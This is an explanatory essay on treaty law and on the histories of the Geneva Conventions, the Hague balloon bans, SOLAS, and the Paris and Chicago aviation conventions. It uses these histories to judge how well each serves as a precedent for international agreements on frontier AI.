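# Human rights, the laws of war, shipping and aviation as precedents for international AI agreements

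## What international agreements are and how to judge whether one worked

An international agreement is a set of rules or promises that two or more states accept. For centuries most such agreements settled borders, alliances and peace terms. Since 1864 states have also agreed on rules for the daily conduct of armies, shipowners, airlines and their own officials. These rules have grown into the laws of war, shipping rules, aviation rules and human rights law. People who want governments to agree on rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite one of these four as a precedent, and some have drawn up plans for an AI agency modeled on those for aviation and shipping. How good a precedent each one is depends on how it works and what it achieved, and both are hard to follow without a few legal terms.

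### Treaties, declarations and technical standards

A treaty is an agreement that binds the states that consent to it. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a glossary from 1999, gives four tests: the parties intend to create legal rights and duties, they have the power to make treaties, international law governs the agreement, and the agreement is in writing. An agreement that meets these tests is a treaty even if it is called a convention, covenant, charter or protocol. "Protocol" often marks an addition to an earlier treaty, and an optional protocol lets willing parties accept obligations that the others do not.

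A declaration is usually a statement of principles that states adopt without taking on a treaty obligation. Governments often choose the word to signal that they are stating aims and not accepting duties, as they did in the Rio Declaration of 1992 on the environment. But a declaration is a treaty if the governments meant it to bind them, as Britain and China did with their Joint Declaration of 1984 on Hong Kong.

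A declaration's provisions can also become binding over time as customary law, the rules that states have long followed and accept as binding whether or not they signed a text. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not drafted as a binding instrument, but the United Nations Treaty Collection cites it as a declaration whose provisions reflected customary law or later became part of it.

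Some treaties contain detailed technical standards. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping rules, sets out one example in *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*. Since that date, new container ships and bulk carriers of 3,000 gross tonnage or more have had to carry an electronic inclinometer, which measures how far a ship leans, or an equivalent. The requirement is binding because it is part of a treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Similarly, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation rules, publishes its Standards and Recommended Practices in annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. A state whose own rules differ from an international aviation standard gives formal notice, which lawyers call filing a difference.

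### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators first settle a text and adopt it. At a conference called for the purpose, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Many international bodies prefer to decide by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no state objects. This protects every government from being outvoted but also lets any one of them block a decision.

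States then sign the treaty, but in most large treaties signing does not yet bind them to its terms. A state that signs shows that it intends to proceed toward joining, and it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It agrees to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty. The time between signing and ratification lets its government win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. States that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

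Even after states ratify a treaty, it may not yet bind any of them. A treaty usually enters into force, meaning it starts to bind, only once a set number of states have ratified it, and sometimes only once particular kinds of state have. Under Article X of SOLAS, in the text that i-law publishes, the treaty would enter into force twelve months after it had been ratified by at least 25 states whose merchant fleets together made up at least half of the world's gross tonnage.

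A state may also join a treaty with reservations, which are statements that exclude or alter the effect of certain provisions for that state. A reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and some treaties allow none. Other states can object to a reservation, and an objecting state can even declare that the treaty will not apply between it and the reserving state. Parties to the same treaty may therefore have different obligations.

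Changing a treaty can be as slow as making one, because by default an amendment needs the consent of all the parties. Many treaties set out a quicker procedure. Shipping now uses tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object.

### The four regimes

The laws of war have no standing legislature, so states write new treaties at diplomatic conferences, often from drafts by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also promotes and monitors the rules. Between these conferences, the parties to the Geneva Conventions can meet to reaffirm the law but cannot take binding decisions, according to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) notice *The conference of High Contracting Parties to the Geneva Conventions*. States are responsible for enforcing the rules themselves, and must search for and try people accused of "grave breaches", the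 most serious violations in wars between states, as ICRC's *Penal repression of violations of IHL* (2026) explains.

Shipping and aviation each have a permanent agency that issues new rules year after year. LISCR's *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026), a digest from Liberia's ship registry, reports that the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted SOLAS amendments at its 111th session that will enter into force on 1 January 2028. A ship's flag state, the country that registers it, has the first responsibility for enforcing the rules, and inspectors in the ports it enters also check it. The IMO audits governments too, and announced in August that it had audited 168 member states, 94% of the total, since audits became mandatory in 2016 (IMO, 2026).

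Human rights law began with a declaration, which has no parties. Treaties that states join one by one came later. Committees called treaty bodies monitor those treaties and can handle complaints from individuals. Bayefsky.com's *Glossary* describes the complaint procedures.

| Regime | Founding text | Parties today | Who makes the rules | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | First Geneva Convention, 1864; the four conventions now in force date from 1949 | 196 | States at diplomatic conferences, often from ICRC drafts | Each state's own commanders and courts; the ICRC monitors |
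| Shipping | Convention that founded the IMO, 1948 | 176 | IMO member states, in committee | Flag states, port inspectors, IMO audits of governments |
| Aviation | Chicago Convention, 1944 | 193 | ICAO's Council | National aviation authorities, ICAO audits of governments |
| Human rights | Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 1948 | None for the declaration; each later treaty has its own list | States, through the United Nations | Treaty bodies |

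The Swiss Federal Archives' *Geneva Conventions* gives the figure for the laws of war as of December 2025, and IMO's *Member States, IGOs and NGOs* gives the one for shipping. The shipping figure is the number of IMO members. Each shipping treaty has its own, often shorter, list of parties.

### Four questions for a precedent

Supporters of an international agreement on AI want it to set safety standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), require governments to share incident reports, limit some uses or lines of development, and provide a way to check that states and firms comply. Competition is part of the reason for doing this across borders. Greenspon (2020), in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, pointed out that firms want to build better AI faster than their rivals, that safety costs money, and that firms' staff,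 investors and customers are spread over many countries. Some of these aims are harder to agree on than others. A government gives up little by accepting a common form for incident reports, but accepting a limit on development means giving up something that a rival might then take.

An older agreement can serve as evidence about any of these jobs only if one knows the answers to four questions:

1. Who joined?
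2. How much did the rules demand?
3. Did states comply?
4. Did conduct change because of the rules?

The number of parties to an agreement is the easiest figure to find and to overrate. Under SOLAS, the size of states' fleets counted as well as the number of states. Similarly, ten of the 40 seats on the IMO's governing Council go to the states with the largest interest in providing shipping services and ten to those with the largest interest in seaborne trade, according to InterManager's *IMO Council 137th Session* (2026). An AI treaty that lacked the few countries where developers build frontier systems would likewise fail to cover most of what it was meant to govern, however many others signed.

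States can also join a treaty without complying with it. Virtually every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, but the ICRC's president, Spoljaric (2026), warned in *At 77, the Geneva Conventions remain indispensable to humanity and global stability* that the promise states made in 1949 is eroding "at an alarming pace". Ultes (2026) reports in *Support for "Global IHL Initiative" to uphold humanity in war* that the ICRC counts more than 130 active armed conflicts, over twice as many as 15 years ago, and sees more violations, such as attacks on health care facilities.

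The conventions regulate conduct in war but do not forbid war, so the number of conflicts does not measure compliance. A rise in attacks on hospitals is relevant to compliance, but it does not show what armies would have done without the conventions. To find out, researchers have to compare a state's conduct after joining with its conduct before, with the conduct of states that stayed out, or with the trend that was already under way. Once every state has joined a treaty, researchers can no longer compare members with non-members.

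### Why a good compliance record can mislead

In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued that states generally keep their treaties and that punishment plays little part in this. They argued that states usually fall short because of vague wording, lack of capacity, or social and economic change beyond their control. They recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. The IMO's audits fit this approach closely, because the IMO describes the findings as a guide to where governments need technical assistance.

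The standard reply is *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), which accepts the finding but not the inference drawn from it. The paper gives the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district without cuts, counts the wrong notes, and finds equally few in both. But the orchestras with less rehearsal may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break.

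A count of violations doesn't show how difficult a treaty was to comply with. Downs and colleagues call this difficulty depth of cooperation, the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so they suggest estimating it from the situation at the time of signing or from the trend in the years before.

Their argument about punishment uses a simple model of trade. Two countries each charge a tariff of 100%. Both would gain from cutting tariffs together, but each would gain more, for a while, by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. The treaty therefore needs a threat that if one side cheats, both will return to high tariffs for some number of periods. A country that cheats gains once, then loses the treaty's benefits for as long as the punishment lasts. Each period counts for 95% as much as the one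 before, so the country loses about 1.85 times the treaty's benefit per period if the punishment lasts two periods (0.95 + 0.90), and 19 times if it is permanent. The treaty holds only if the gain from cheating is no larger than this loss.

As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In the model, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of endless punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19%. The exact figures depend on the preferences the model assumes, and only the direction of the effect applies to real treaties. An observer who studied only the 5% treaty would correctly report excellent compliance and little need for enforcement, but those findings would not help predict whether a treaty requiring a 30% cut would hold.

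Downs and colleagues then looked for the pattern in real agreements. The first accord from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, when the Americans had none under construction and the Soviets could finish those they had begun. The second left room for total nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most of the early cuts in emissions came before ratification, though that judgement dates from 1996 and covers only the protocol's first years. By contrast, the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, which they rank as the most ambitious arms control agreement up to 1996, also had the most violations. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of close to 36,000 tons despite a limit of 33,000, and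 the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%.

Their best evidence comes from trade, where enforcement grew as the rules became stricter. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a consensus rule let the losing side in a dispute veto the ruling against it. When governments founded the World Trade Organization and accepted deeper commitments, they reversed this rule so that a ruling stood unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it.

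The argument is weakest on the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, which made deep cuts with little provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have built without the treaties. This is reasonable, but the same defence could be used to reclassify almost any awkward case as shallow. They also concede that their case fails if few treaties involve a real temptation to cheat. Some treaties involve no such temptation because they solve coordination problems. When pilots and controllers need the same radio phrases, for example, a state that goes its own way mainly hurts itself, so the rule needs no threat of punishment.

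Aviation and shipping have many rules of this sort, but they also have rules that cost owners money and so give them a reason to cut corners. A good record with the first kind is evidence that a shared AI incident format would work, but poor evidence that a limit on AI development would.

### Treaties that nobody cites

States filter out demanding treaties before they sign, and writers looking for models then seldom include agreements that collapsed or never gathered enough ratifications. Greenspon chose eleven examples for AI governance, from the World Trade Organization and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 to a scientists' conference on gene-splicing. He acknowledged that most of them were successes and named a set of guidelines on cryptography as a more limited case. Readers can learn from such a list what working agreements have in common, but they can't tell which of those features made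 the difference without knowing whether failed agreements had them too.

Failed agreements are not hard to find. In 1986 negotiators drew up a treaty to extend the law of treaties to agreements with international organisations, but 13 years later it had still not entered into force, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection.

A few authors do examine failures as well as successes. In *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) compare a European project that produced a workable definition of nanomaterials with a European directive on environmental data, whose specifications, written for static datasets in 2007, clashed with later technology such as live sensor networks. Their most telling case was both a success and a failure. In 1865 delegates from twenty nations agreed on common telegraph standards before incompatible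 systems could become established. The arrangement worked for decades on mutual trust and shared profit, and in 1913 it could reasonably have been listed as a model agreement. In the First World War, Britain cut Germany's undersea cables and read the German messages that then had to travel over British-controlled lines. Faveri and colleagues conclude that AI arrangements should depend on verification and assume that trust will at some point break down.

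## 1864 to 1939: the first treaties on war wounded, ships and aircraft

In August 1864, a year before the telegraph delegates met, representatives of sixteen states gathered in Geneva to write rules for future wars. Their treaty, prompted by a battle five years earlier, protected wounded soldiers and the people who treated them.

### Solferino and the Geneva Convention

On 24 June 1859 a French and Piedmontese army fought the Austrians near Solferino in northern Italy. Fifteen hours of fighting left 6,000 dead and nearly 40,000 wounded, according to *Birth of an idea*, a history of how the Red Cross began (Bugnion, 2012). The French army had four veterinarians for every 1,000 horses but only one doctor for every 1,000 men, and it had left about 180 doctors behind for lack of transport. It took six days to remove about 10,000 wounded from the field.

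Henry Dunant, a businessman from Geneva, had come to ask Napoleon III for help with an indebted company in Algeria. He spent three days nursing the wounded in a nearby town, and in 1862 he published *A Memory of Solferino*. The book proposed that volunteers form relief societies in peacetime and that governments agree on a binding principle to protect the volunteers in war.

Bugnion describes an immediate and enthusiastic response to Dunant's book, but Sánchez-Martínez found that about half of the people Dunant sent it to did not reply and that the press took little notice. Gustave Moynier, a lawyer who chaired a Geneva charity, did most of the organising. In February 1863 the charity appointed him, Dunant and three others to a committee, which later became the ICRC.

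This committee almost left out the legal protection. Moynier thought governments would never grant neutral status to army medical staff, so Dunant had a circular proposing it printed in Berlin without asking his colleagues. When delegates from fourteen governments came to Geneva that October, the committee still had no plan to discuss the idea. Johan Basting, a Dutch army doctor, had to tell Moynier that this point interested the governments most.

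Army doctors had practical reasons to want a treaty protecting medical staff and the wounded. Before the French Revolution, opposing generals often agreed where each side would put its medical posts and then left them alone. One nineteenth-century doctor found 291 such agreements, the latest from 1800. The custom then died out, and conscription made soldiers easy to replace, so armies neglected their medical services. Aid posts had to stand far from the fighting, and fractures shifted and wounds festered on the long journeys there. When an army retreated, its doctors had to abandon their patients or become prisoners. In 1859 the French and Piedmontese locked captured Austrian doctors in a fortress in Milan while their own wounded went without care.

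Neutral status for doctors therefore helped each army's own men. Each army also gave up very little by agreeing to it, since shooting or imprisoning the other side's doctors rarely won a battle. After the diplomatic conference of August 1864, the Swiss delegates reported to their government that there had been no opposing interests to reconcile. The only real dispute was over volunteer nurses. The French delegates had no authority to sign a text that mentioned these volunteers, so the conference left them out, on the understanding that volunteers under military discipline would count as army medical staff.

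The treaty is short. In the text that the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library publishes, its ten articles provide as follows:

- **Articles 1 and 2:** Military hospitals, ambulances (which then meant mobile field hospitals) and their staff are neutral while they have wounded to care for. A hospital loses this status if a military force holds it.
- **Articles 3 and 4:** Medical staff in territory that the enemy occupies may go on working or return to their own side. Ambulances keep their equipment, but military hospitals do not.
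- **Article 5:** Local people who help the wounded remain free. A household that shelters them need not house troops and pays less toward any war levy.
- **Article 6:** Armies must collect and treat the wounded of every nation. They must send home those who can no longer serve, and may send home others who agree not to fight again in the same war.
- **Article 7:** Hospitals fly a flag with a red cross on white, and staff may wear an armband with the same sign.
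- **Articles 8 to 10:** Commanders-in-chief carry out the rules, other governments may join, and signatories should ratify within four months.

Twelve states signed the treaty at once, according to the encyclopedia entry *First Geneva Convention*. Sweden and Norway joined that December, Britain in 1865 and Austria in 1866. The treaty entered into force on 22 June 1865. It eventually had 72 parties, according to *Geneva Convention, 1864*, a copy of the ICRC's record on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. A second conference in 1868 drew up articles to extend the rules to war at sea, but states never ratified them.

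The convention provided for no court, penalty or monitor. The Geneva committee planned to dissolve itself once the treaty existed, because its members expected states to feel honour bound to comply and the national relief societies to deal with one another directly. But when the Franco-Prussian War broke out in 1870, the French and German societies quarrelled from the first days, postal links broke down, and both sides asked the committee to carry their messages. It has acted as a neutral intermediary ever since.

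It is harder to say how many lives the treaty saved. Bugnion writes that no treaty has ever had such an impact on relations between enemies, but he spent much of his career at the ICRC and does not compare survival before and after 1864. There is much better evidence that states wanted the rule. They ratified the treaty quickly, and revised and extended it in 1906, in 1929 and in the four conventions of 1949.

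### The Hague conferences and the ban on bombing from balloons

The Russian government called the First Hague Peace Conference in 1899 and included in its programme a ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. States had restricted a new weapon before, renouncing small exploding bullets at St Petersburg in 1868, but those bullets already existed. By 1899 armies had used balloons only on a small scale, and much of the talk about war from the air was speculation, according to the ICRC's note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*.

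William Crozier, an American delegate and army officer, gave the main argument for a temporary ban. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration*, he argued that balloon crews could not aim, so their bombs might hit people and property unconnected to the fighting, and the attacker would gain nothing. But he expected the machines to improve, so he proposed a five-year ban. Historians disagree about what the Americans wanted. A. Pearce Higgins wrote that Crozier tried hard to make the ban permanent, whereas M. W. Royse counted the delegation among the most active opponents of a permanent ban. Crozier's five-year proposal fits Royse's account better.

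Despite its name, the declaration was a treaty. It applied only in wars between its parties, and it stopped applying if a state outside the treaty joined the war, according to the text in ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*. Britain did not sign it. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia all ratified it, according to Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, in the Dutch government's treaty database.

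The ban ran from September 1900 to September 1905. Russia and Japan fought a major war during that time, and neither bombed the other from the air, but neither had an aircraft that could have done much damage. Their compliance is a clear case of what Downs and colleagues warned about, where states keep a treaty because it doesn't require them to give anything up.

By the second conference, in 1907, aeroplanes had flown and engineers had built steerable airships. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. Lord Reay, for Britain, argued that land and sea gave armies enough room to fight and that it would be better to keep fighting out of the air. A press report from that August, Papers Past's *Peace Conference*, says thirty powers supported Belgium in committee, five opposed it, including France and Russia, and nine abstained. Germany would agree only if everyone else did.

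The conference adopted the renewal anyway, to last until the close of a third peace conference. That conference never met, so the declaration is formally still in force. Among the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified it. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia do not appear on the list in Overheid.nl's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907), and Turkey, Greece and Bulgaria signed but did not ratify. *Proposed Rules for the Regulation of Aerial Warfare*, an article written after the First World War, judged the declaration to be of little value because the main military states of Europe had not joined.

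Italian airmen dropped bombs on Turkish forces in Libya in 1911, as Warren (2022) recounts, and German pilots bombed Paris in August 1914 and England by that December. None of these attacks broke the ban, since neither Italy nor Germany had joined it. Britain had ratified the ban, but it did not apply in a war against Germany, so Britain did not break it either when a British aeroplane destroyed a German airship in its shed at Düsseldorf in October 1914.

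Before the war, some people had seen a rare chance to ban fighting in the air. Airminded's *Ban the airship* (2010) reproduces an early appeal for such a ban. Others had said that men who fought on land and water might as well fight in the air. The appeal replied that nobody had ever had a practical chance to ban the weapons of land and water, and that the world would lose nothing if a ban delayed flying by a few years. The argument about timing was sound, but it gave neither France nor Germany a reason to stop while the other might continue.

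Delegates had more success with a rule that did not depend on the type of weapon. The 1907 regulations on land warfare forbid attacks on undefended towns. When a permanent ban on air attack failed, the conference added the words "by whatever means" to this rule to cover bombing. States could accept this because it left them free to build aircraft. The rule had a large gap because a commander could argue that any city with troops or guns in it was defended.

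The Martens clause is a still more general rule. It is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer who proposed it in 1899 to end a deadlock over civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The larger military powers wanted to be able to punish these civilians, while Belgium and other small states wanted the law to protect them. Martens suggested stating that international law would still protect people in cases the treaty did not cover. According to the preamble to the *Convention respecting the laws and customs of war on land* (1907), that law comes from established custom, "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience".

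Under the clause, an act is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it, so a government cannot defend a new weapon just by pointing out that no treaty mentions it. Lawyers still disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon illegal. It does not define humanity or public conscience, so each government can interpret it in its own favour.

### The *Titanic* and the safety of life at sea

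On the night of 14 April 1912 the British liner *Titanic* hit an iceberg on her first voyage, and more than 1,500 people died. Her lifeboats had room for only about half of those on board. This was legal because British lifeboat requirements did not increase for ships above 10,000 tons, and the *Titanic* was more than four times that size. Another ship, the *Californian*, lay nearby, but her only radio operator had gone to bed.

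Britain proposed an international conference, and thirteen countries agreed on the first version of SOLAS, the safety-of-life-at-sea treaty, in London on 20 January 1914. Several of its rules addressed specific failures in the Titanic disaster. Passenger ships had to carry enough lifeboats for everyone and hold lifeboat drills, as HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea* explains. Ships with more than 50 people on board had to carry radio, and some classes had to keep a continuous radio watch. The treaty also covered watertight and fire-resistant bulkheads, firefighting equipment and a North Atlantic ice patrol, according to Ships & Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*.

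The treaty was to enter into force on 1 July 1915. *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914* (Phillips and Sirkar, 2012) reports that many countries, including the United States, suspended ratification when war broke out, and that the treaty never took effect. Trade Only Today (2014) reports that only five countries had signed by the time war broke out. That figure probably refers to ratifications, because the delegates had signed the text in January 1914.

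Countries adopted some of the treaty's measures even though it was not in force. Britain passed its own Merchant Shipping Act in 1914, and the ice patrol began work that year. The patrol was easy to continue because every shipping nation on the route benefited from its reports and no owner had to rebuild a ship. Lifeboats and bulkheads cost owners money, and without the treaty each country could decide how much to require of its own fleet.

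Eighteen countries met in London in 1929 and updated the 1914 text's rules on construction, lifeboats, fire and radio, keeping its structure. The new version entered into force in 1933, the first SOLAS convention to do so. States had no quick way to update it for new ships and equipment. IMO's *History of SOLAS* lists further versions in 1948 and 1960, each of which states had to negotiate and ratify afresh.

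### The Paris air convention of 1919

Before the First World War, lawyers disagreed about whether the air was open to all, like the high seas, or belonged to the country below. The military risks of open skies were already clear in April 1913, when a German airship crossed into France and landed at Lunéville. Its crew came down to show that they were not spying. The French accepted this, but they also studied the airship's design, which Germany had kept secret and which included a platform that seemed to be meant for a machine gun.

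The First World War settled the question of whether states control the airspace above them. A commission of the Paris Peace Conference drew up the *Convention Relating to the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1919), which the Allied governments signed on 13 October. Article 1 recognises that every power has "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air space above its territory". The parties also agreed to let one another's civil aircraft fly over their territory in peacetime. The Chicago Convention of 1944 repeats the sovereignty rule almost word for word.

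The preamble, in the English text held by the Czech Chamber of Deputies, states that universal rules would be "to the interest of all". That was true of most of the technical rules in the eight annexes, which covered aircraft markings, airworthiness, pilots' licences, lights and signals, maps, weather reports and similar matters. Most were coordination rules, which a state had little to gain by breaking.

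The drafters also created the International Commission for Air Navigation to keep these rules up to date. It could change every annex except the one on customs by three quarters of all possible votes. A change bound all parties once the commission had notified them, even those that had voted against it, and no parliament had to ratify it.

Votes were unequal at first. The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan each received the smallest whole number of votes that would give the five a combined majority. If twenty other states had joined, each of the five would have had five votes, for a total of 25 against the others' 20. Changing an annex would then have needed 34 of the 45 votes, so the five could not have done it by themselves, and none of them could have blocked it alone. Later amendments gave every state one vote.

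The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. The commission worked under the League of Nations, which the Senate refused to let the country join. Senator Philander Knox, a leading opponent of the League, had the text printed as U.S. Senate's *International Air Navigation* (1919). American lawyers also asked whether the Senate could constitutionally approve a treaty that gave a foreign commission what might be police powers. The commission's power to amend the technical annexes made the rules easy to update, but it was also a reason for the country to stay out. In 1928 the United States joined a separate convention for the Americas, signed in Havana, which had no technical annexes and no commission to amend them.

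Article 5 of the 1919 air navigation convention barred parties from admitting aircraft from countries outside the convention, except by special and temporary permission. The drafters meant this as an incentive to join, but at first it kept some countries away. Several neutral countries in Europe objected because Germany was outside the convention, and a neighbour that joined would have had to restrict its air traffic with Germany. The parties later loosened the article, and the list of states in UK Parliament's *Convention for the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1919) includes Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway, but not Germany.

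### Disasters and advantages

The Battle of Solferino and the sinking of the *Titanic* each led quickly to a treaty text, in the second case within 21 months. Both disasters showed negotiators specific failures to correct and gave them an answer to anyone who called the danger theoretical. But a disaster does not ensure that states will ratify a treaty, and no SOLAS convention entered into force until nearly 21 years after the sinking.

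Other disasters of the period produced no treaty. Wounded soldiers suffered much the same neglect in the Crimean War of 1854 to 1856, and Britain responded by reforming its own army medical service. Britain's delegate came to Geneva in 1863 with doubts about relief societies, because he thought governments should do the work themselves. The air raids of the First World War led jurists to draft a code for air warfare in 1923, but no government ratified it. Commanders had learned from the raids that bombing was useful, as well as how much it could harm civilians.

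A better explanation is whether a rule took away some states' advantage over others. The Geneva Convention helped every army recover its own wounded. Safety rules at sea were expensive, but a common standard stopped less careful rivals from undercutting careful shipowners, so owners had some reason to want their competitors bound too. A ban on bombing offered no such benefit to a country that expected to be good at bombing.

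The two lists of parties to the balloon ban fit this explanation closely. In 1899, when nobody could bomb effectively from the air, the continental powers ratified and Britain stayed out. By 1907 France and Germany had moved ahead in airships and refused to join. Britain, which was behind them and relied on the sea for its defence, now ratified. *Aerial Bombardment*, an interwar study, concluded that no state had ever voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage.

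This is a problem for anyone who hopes to limit a military use of AI before armies come to depend on it. Governments may agree early because they do not yet know what they are giving up, as they did in 1899, so their agreement is a poor guide to what they will do later. The five-year limit let France and Germany wait for the ban to expire. A permanent ban would at least have forced them to withdraw openly to build bombers, though their votes in 1907 suggest they might well have done so.

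## 1944: how the Chicago conference created common aviation rules

The Paris air convention of 1919 never bound the United States, and by 1944 nobody could run a world air system without the Americans. They had almost all the available transport aircraft and the factories to build more. Adolf Berle, the assistant secretary of state who led the US delegation, acknowledged this in remarks printed in Papers Past's *The Air Conference*. In September the US government invited other countries to a conference in Chicago, which ran from 1 November to 7 December. ICAO's *List of Delegates* names 52 governments. Takada's *The Soviet Attitude in the Creation of the Postwar Aviation Order* points out that the Chicago conference was the third large conference on the post-war order that year, after Bretton Woods on money and Dumbarton Oaks on the future United Nations.

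### What the Americans and the British wanted

The American government wanted its airlines to fly wherever they could find passengers. *Cranborne to Commonwealth Government* (Cranborne, 1944) reports that in late November 1943 the British embassy in Washington judged that American aims might include at least one American service around the world and commercial entry into every major country. Papers Past's *Aviation Conference* reports that the British thought such competition would be ruinous. They wanted an international authority with power over routes, fares and the number of flights.

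On 20 October, the British diplomat Michael Wright gave Berle a short account of the plan, which Berle attached to his notes (Berle 1944, *Memorandum of Conversation*). The number of flights on a route would match the traffic, with a margin of extra capacity. Each country would receive a quota based on the passengers, mail and cargo taken on in its territory. An efficient airline could use the margin to win customers from an inefficient one, but no country would have to pay heavy subsidies to keep its place on a route.

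The Americans thought the formula favoured Britain. A New Yorker who flew to London and back would board once in each country, so the return flight would count toward the British quota. Papers Past's *Air Transport* records this complaint from the middle of the conference.

Berle offered Wright much less. He would discuss minimum fares, but he wanted the airlines to set them at their own conference, as shipping lines did. He favoured no limit on the number of flights, though he would consider a rule that an airline could add flights only after its planes had run full for, say, ninety days. He would let an international body collect the traffic reports that proved this, but not decide who flew. If "equitable distribution" meant shifting traffic from one country's airlines to another's, he wrote, "we were against it, lock, stock, and barrel". Wright saw "a head-on collision" over the powers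 of the new body.

Neither side objected to common technical rules. *McVey to Bruce*, a message between two Australian officials, reports that before the conference Berle expected the authority to be limited to safety and operating standards and to facilities such as radio and weather services, with countries arranging routes among themselves. The American ICAO invitation also gave technical matters their own committee, so the organisers had separated safety from commerce before the bargaining began.

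That August, the Soviet government accepted a similar limit in a preliminary understanding with Washington that the new body should have only consultative and technical functions, as Papers Past's *American Victory* reports. The Soviet government then stayed away from the conference. Its news agency, Tass, blamed the presence of Switzerland, Portugal and Spain, which it called hostile to the Soviet Union, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Civil Aviation* (1944). Six Soviet delegates turned back after reaching Winnipeg, and Time magazine treated the real reason as a mystery. The Soviet Union joined ICAO only in 1970.

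### The five freedoms and the bargain of December 1944

Delegates divided the commercial question into five "freedoms of the air". The first lets an airline fly over a country without landing, and the second lets it land there for fuel or repairs. The third lets it carry passengers, mail and cargo from its home country to another, and the fourth lets it carry traffic back. The fifth lets it carry traffic between two foreign countries along its route.

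Long routes depended on the fifth freedom. Without it, as the American Historical Association explained at the time, an airline flying from New York to Calcutta could not replace the passengers who got off on the way. But the fifth freedom also exposed other countries' airlines to American competition close to home. An airline with a route from New York to Athens through London and Paris could add flights just to compete for the busy traffic between London and Paris. Berle had told Wright that the number of flights should depend on traffic along the whole route, which would have prevented this, but the two governments could not agree on a rule.

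Britain and the United States seemed to have a deal on 17 November. Five days later Churchill (1944) complained to Roosevelt that new proposals had reopened the dispute. He said that if the Americans could not confirm the deal, the conference should agree on the common ground and postpone the rest. Roosevelt (1944) replied that failure might have serious repercussions. Lord Swinton, who led the British delegation, then moved that the conference approve its technical decisions and refer all unfinished business to the Council of the new organisation. On 1 December Churchill wrote as if the conference had already accepted this. The next day Roosevelt told him that the conference had deferred the motion, and appealed for a more substantial agreement.

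The conference produced a set of separate treaties. The main one, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, contains the rules on air navigation and establishes the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under its Article 6, an airline needs a country's permission to run a scheduled service there. A second treaty grants the first two freedoms of the air, and Britain announced that it would sign it, according to the Evening Post's *20 Years' Advance* (1944). A third grants all five. The Americans had wanted to make this third treaty an optional part of the convention, but the British succeeded in keeping it separate, according to a report in Papers Past.

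The third treaty soon failed. A state could join it and still opt out of the fifth freedom, as the U.S. State Department later noted. Only 15 nations accepted it, and in July 1946 the United States withdrew because it could not rely on the treaty to open routes for its airlines, according to Papers Past's *Chicago Air Agreement*. By then the United States had made a separate deal with Britain in Bermuda. President Truman said there would be "no control of frequencies" under that deal (Truman Library, 1946). Countries have traded landing rights mainly through bilateral deals ever since.

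The convention kept traces of the British plan. Article 44 lists preventing "economic waste caused by unreasonable competition" among ICAO's aims, but the convention gave ICAO no power to allot routes or fix fares. Article 67 requires international airlines to file traffic reports and financial statements with ICAO, which is close to the modest role that Berle had described to Wright.

### How ICAO makes a rule

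The convention entered into force on 4 April 1947, thirty days after the 26th state ratified or joined it. States promise in Article 37 to work toward "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" wherever it would improve air navigation. The article lists eleven subjects, including airworthiness, pilots' licences, air traffic control, weather information and accident investigation, and lets ICAO add others that concern safety, regularity and efficiency.

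ICAO calls its rules on these subjects Standards and Recommended Practices. ICAO considers it necessary for all states to apply the standards, and desirable for them to apply the recommended practices. It now maintains more than 12,000 of these rules in 19 annexes to the convention.

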